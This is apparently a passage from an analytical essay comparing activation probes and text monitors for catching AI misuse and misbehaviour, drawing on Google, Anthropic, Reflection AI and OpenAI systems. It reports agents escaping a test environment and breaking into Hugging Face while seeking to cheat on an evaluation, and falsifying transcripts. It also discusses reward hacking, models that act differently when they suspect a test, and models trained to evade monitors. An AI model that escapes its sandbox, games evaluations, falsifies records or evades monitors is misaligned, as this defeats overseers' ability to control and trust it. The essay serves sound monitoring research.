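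A cascade can also save compute without detecting much. Liu's two-stage cascade used 72% as much compute as running both of its detectors on every question, but both approaches were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.538 for the cascade and 0.532 for running both detectors.

To catch residual cases, a company would have to run the probe on every response and accept its alarms even when the text doesn't support them. It could also use a second, looser threshold on the same probe to decide which responses to send to the language model. The stricter threshold needs its own budget for reruns or other checks.

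## What deployed monitoring systems show

Google and Anthropic have both built activation probes for commercial models, and OpenAI lists probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its own agents. This work has addressed practical problems that would also arise with Young's third tier, such as very long inputs and the computation needed to check every response. But most of these probes are designed to detect dangerous requests from users, which are usually apparent in the text.

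### Gemini and million-token prompts

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes the user's prompt and don't monitor its thinking or answer.

Google DeepMind's researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a request placed before, after or in the middle of a large amount of ordinary code. The last column is a weighted average of all the tests, long and short, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

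| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
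| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

As the earlier pooling examples suggested, averaging missed nearly all the short requests, while using only the highest-scoring tokens raised more false alarms.

The windowed probe is a compromise between averaging scores over the whole prompt and taking the highest single-token score. It uses attention weights to average the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens, then keeps the highest average. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a long prompt score 4 and the rest score −2. The average over the whole prompt is close to −2, but the best window averages 4. If only one token scores 4, its window averages −1.4 with equal weights, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alert.

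This fixed the problem with length but not every problem with unfamiliar inputs. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had worked into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

The researchers also paired a probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and the language model decides the rest. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A very high probe score therefore raises an alarm even if a text reader would have disagreed, as it must in a monitor for residual cases.

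Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and the researchers write that their findings informed the deployment. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how the deployed probes perform.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic published figures from real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system meant to stop people from using Claude to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper compares four versions of the system, each attacked by paid testers. An attack counted as a *serious vulnerability* if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

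| Version | Extra computation, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply with its prompt | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

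The second version addressed a weakness of screening answers alone. A reply can look harmless by itself but plainly dangerous when read with the question, so the classifier needs to see both.

In the final version, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. Its training favours evidence that persists over several tokens, and in use it keeps a running average of its scores. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

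$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{text}}.$$

Suppose the system refuses when $z$ is above 0. If the probe scores 4 and the text classifier −3, the total is 0.85 and the system refuses. If the probe scores 2 instead, the total is −0.25 and the system allows the exchange. A strong enough probe score can therefore override the text classifier, as in Google's cascade.

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran this version on production traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means the system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the text classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. In a million queries, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so the text classifier cleared around 99% of what the probe flagged. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% even if every refusal was a mistake. The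 miss rate on real traffic is unknown.

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The gain in security over the third version is less certain, because the estimate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version were as vulnerable as the third, 198,000 attack queries would still reveal at most one vulnerability about half the time. The final version also refused slightly more real queries than the third.

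Cunningham and colleagues report a result that bears directly on Young's argument. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they used for scoring, which slightly inflates every combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well. This is the best evidence from a production system that probes and text monitors miss different cases.

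### A probe for agents' work

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a probe they built for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. An agent's conversation can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and mix harmless and harmful work, so they wanted a probe that would raise an alarm at the harmful part and then stop.

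The probe has about 350,000 weights and was trained on more than a million passages labelled by a language model. Each passage was part of a conversation, such as one request or one action with the reasoning behind it. The probe compresses Beam's activations at each token into 64 numbers and updates a running memory of 128 numbers, so its score can depend on what came earlier.

The next table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a large open model that was given the same conversations and a written policy to apply. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

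| Share flagged in the test set | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Conversations with any harmful passage | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Entirely harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the looser setting, the probe was much better at locating harm but only slightly better at detecting whether any was present. When the researchers read passages that the probe had flagged but that were labeled harmless, many seemed harmful, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

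The results varied with the source of the conversations. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful conversations in the researchers' synthetic data but 73% in deployment data. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection, the probe flagged 18 at the looser setting, while Kimi K3 flagged one when scoring whole sessions. When few false alarms were allowed, language models also did better than the probe on short, isolated requests.

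Recorded attacks gave a more practical test. An automated attacker had got past Beam's own safeguards in 8.27% of its attempts. With the probe added, 0.56% of attempts would have succeeded without being flagged. At least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours. The attacker had never faced the probe, so one that could adapt to it would probably do better.

### Labels that came from reading the text

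These systems show that a company can run a probe on every conversation, at an acceptable cost and with few false alarms. They show much less about residual cases, mainly because of how their developers labelled the data.

Anthropic trained its probe on scores from a text classifier. Reflection AI's labels came from a language model that reasoned through a series of policy questions about each passage. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of Google's prompts. In each case, a person or a model had found the evidence by reading the text. If Reflection AI's labels count as the truth, the text monitor that produced them has a perfect score by definition, and Kimi K3's 72.7% shows only that one quick reading is less accurate than a slow one. Alfano and colleagues make the same point about their labelling process.

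A company could not directly apply one of these probes to Young's 1,236 silent responses, because the training data has no labels for whether a cue changed an answer.

The evidence is more relevant to text that contains the information in a form that a monitor can't easily understand. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a study in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. This is an advantage of using activations, but text written in cipher still contains the request.

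Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to the third tier's purpose because it deals with misbehaviour by the model itself. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating rather than by doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear signal in the activations that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect that signal in real time. The probes would be evidence for a third tier only if they caught cheating that a good monitor of the model's actions and thinking had missed.

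### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the nearest thing to Young's proposal in use. The system watches for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by the company's own models, and has four automated layers:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the case |
| 2 | An agent that investigates it |
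| 3 | An automated investigation |

People then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has outsiders try to defeat the system.

OpenAI elsewhere describes the system as chain-of-thought monitoring, so it also covers thinking tokens. In November, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had so far also relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI has a reason to want monitoring that goes beyond the chain of thought, because it accepts that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

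All three kinds of evidence therefore appear in one company's monitoring, but whether this catches residual cases depends on how the layers connect. If the probes only choose what the reviewer reads, and the reviewer can dismiss a case because the text looks innocent, the system will miss residual cases, as the cascade calculation showed. If a strong probe score goes to the investigating agent however innocent the text looks, the agent might find evidence outside the conversation, such as a changed file or an unexpected network connection. That would work for many kinds of agent misbehaviour, but it wouldn't help with a one-letter answer to an exam question.

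The most useful number would be the count of confirmed cases that the probes flagged after the reviewer had read both the actions and the thinking and found nothing. The studies from Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI can't provide an equivalent, because none of them reports results for all of Young's tiers on the same cases. Google's probes covered only prompts. Anthropic measured a probe and a text classifier together, but didn't score the thinking and the answer separately. Reflection AI's conversations included the model's reasoning, but each monitor received it with the rest of the conversation.

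METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the monitoring system that OpenAI was using in July 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the system didn't monitor reinforcement learning runs when testing began. By late October, according to OpenAI, it covered every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

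### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

OpenAI was not running its current chain-of-thought monitor during the incident. According to the company's own report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor would have "caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

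The company is judging its own product after the incident, and a monitor has an advantage on an incident its developers have already studied. The claim is still plausible, because the agents left a lot of readable reasoning behind. Henry is right that the incident doesn't show that monitoring failed.

The share of traffic a monitor covers can matter more than its recall. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall runs on 60% of a company's traffic, and misbehaviour is equally common in the other 40%. The monitor catches 54% of the bad cases. Adding a probe that raises recall to 95% would increase this to 57%, while running the original monitor on all traffic would increase it to 90%. A company in this position should extend its second tier to all traffic before it builds a third.

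METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Henry, they had the message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' written reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but it couldn't rule out having missed better attempts. This finding may be consistent with 凤凰网's report that the reasoning itself was intact, since a transcript also records actions and their results.

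Nobody seems to have examined activations. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51 pages and found no use of the word "activation" in either. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it.

Henry argues that activations would have been valuable because they don't depend on what the agents chose to write. The post's best example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions they thought carried this suspicion. With some of those directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, while random directions had no such effect. Anthropic's interpretation was fairly benign, that recognising a test mostly reminded the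 model of its principles, but the experiment still revealed something that the original transcripts did not.

However, that experiment was a planned study of a model whose weights the researchers had, while the break-in was a long episode involving many agents. Henry concedes that current techniques struggle with such episodes, and that probes like Henry's detect the presence of a concept rather than an intention. The incident strongly supports running a text monitor everywhere, but it is only weak evidence about what probes would have added.

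### Access, retraining and storage

Outside investigators usually can't see a closed model's raw thinking or activations unless the company gives them access. As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and probing its activations. These might help investigators interpret the text, but they can't record what happened inside the closed model, so this method doesn't replace the third tier.

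Access to monitor scores inside the company needs limits too, because training a model against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. OpenAI lists monitoring without encouraging evasion as a separate part of its work. Alfano and colleagues haven't tested whether their probe works on a model that tries to evade it, and they expect this question to matter most if developers use probe scores in training. The safest arrangement is to give the scores to the people who handle incidents and keep the scores out of the training reward.

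#### A new probe for each model

A text monitor can read any model's output, but a probe's weights apply to only one model because the same position in the list of activations can mean something different in another. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, then used a probe based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations in the final system.

Most labels for misuse probes can be reused across models, because a request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it. Alfano and colleagues collected Beam's activations by running recorded conversations through it, including conversations that other models had produced.

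A probe for hint-driven answers needs new labels for each new model, because a hint such as a professor's opinion may change one model's answer but not its successor's. Developers would have to run the new model with and without the hints to get those labels, then choose a layer, fit the probe and set the threshold again.

Google's researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version of each that did best on validation data. This reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points in the median case, compared with 3.9 points for moving from the simplest design to the best one. They also had an automated system try about 2,500 designs, which closed roughly half of the gap between a standard attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. Such automation could make frequent retraining more manageable, though it can't supply missing labels.

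#### Delay

A probe needs very little computation, but the software still has to collect the activations and wait for the score. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead with Beam running on four chips and serving 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared one of the chips, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower than without a probe. Sharing is therefore the better choice unless the extra chip would otherwise be idle.

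How much delay a company can accept depends on what the alarm is for. To block a dangerous reply, the company has to act before the user sees it. In 66% of the harmful conversations that Alfano and colleagues tested, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage. It came later in 28%, and there was no alarm in the other 6%. According to OpenAI, there was more than a day to act in the Hugging Face case, so even a slow monitor could have been fast enough.

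#### What to keep

Activations take up far more space than text. Llama-3.3-70B produces 80 lists of 8,192 numbers for every token, one per layer. At two bytes per number, the activations for 4,000 thinking tokens fill about 5.2 gigabytes, while the text fills about 16 kilobytes. Keeping only the layer the probe uses reduces this to 66 megabytes, and keeping only the probe's score for each token takes about 8 kilobytes.

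A company that keeps the exact tokens and the model's weights doesn't need to store most activations, because it can recompute them later, with small numerical differences, by running the tokens through the model again. It can also apply probes that didn't exist at the time of the original run. This works only while the model is still available, and it wasn't available to the people investigating the break-in. The stored text also has to be out of the agents' reach. For a suspected residual case, the company also needs the complete original prompt, because any rerun without the cue has to start from it.
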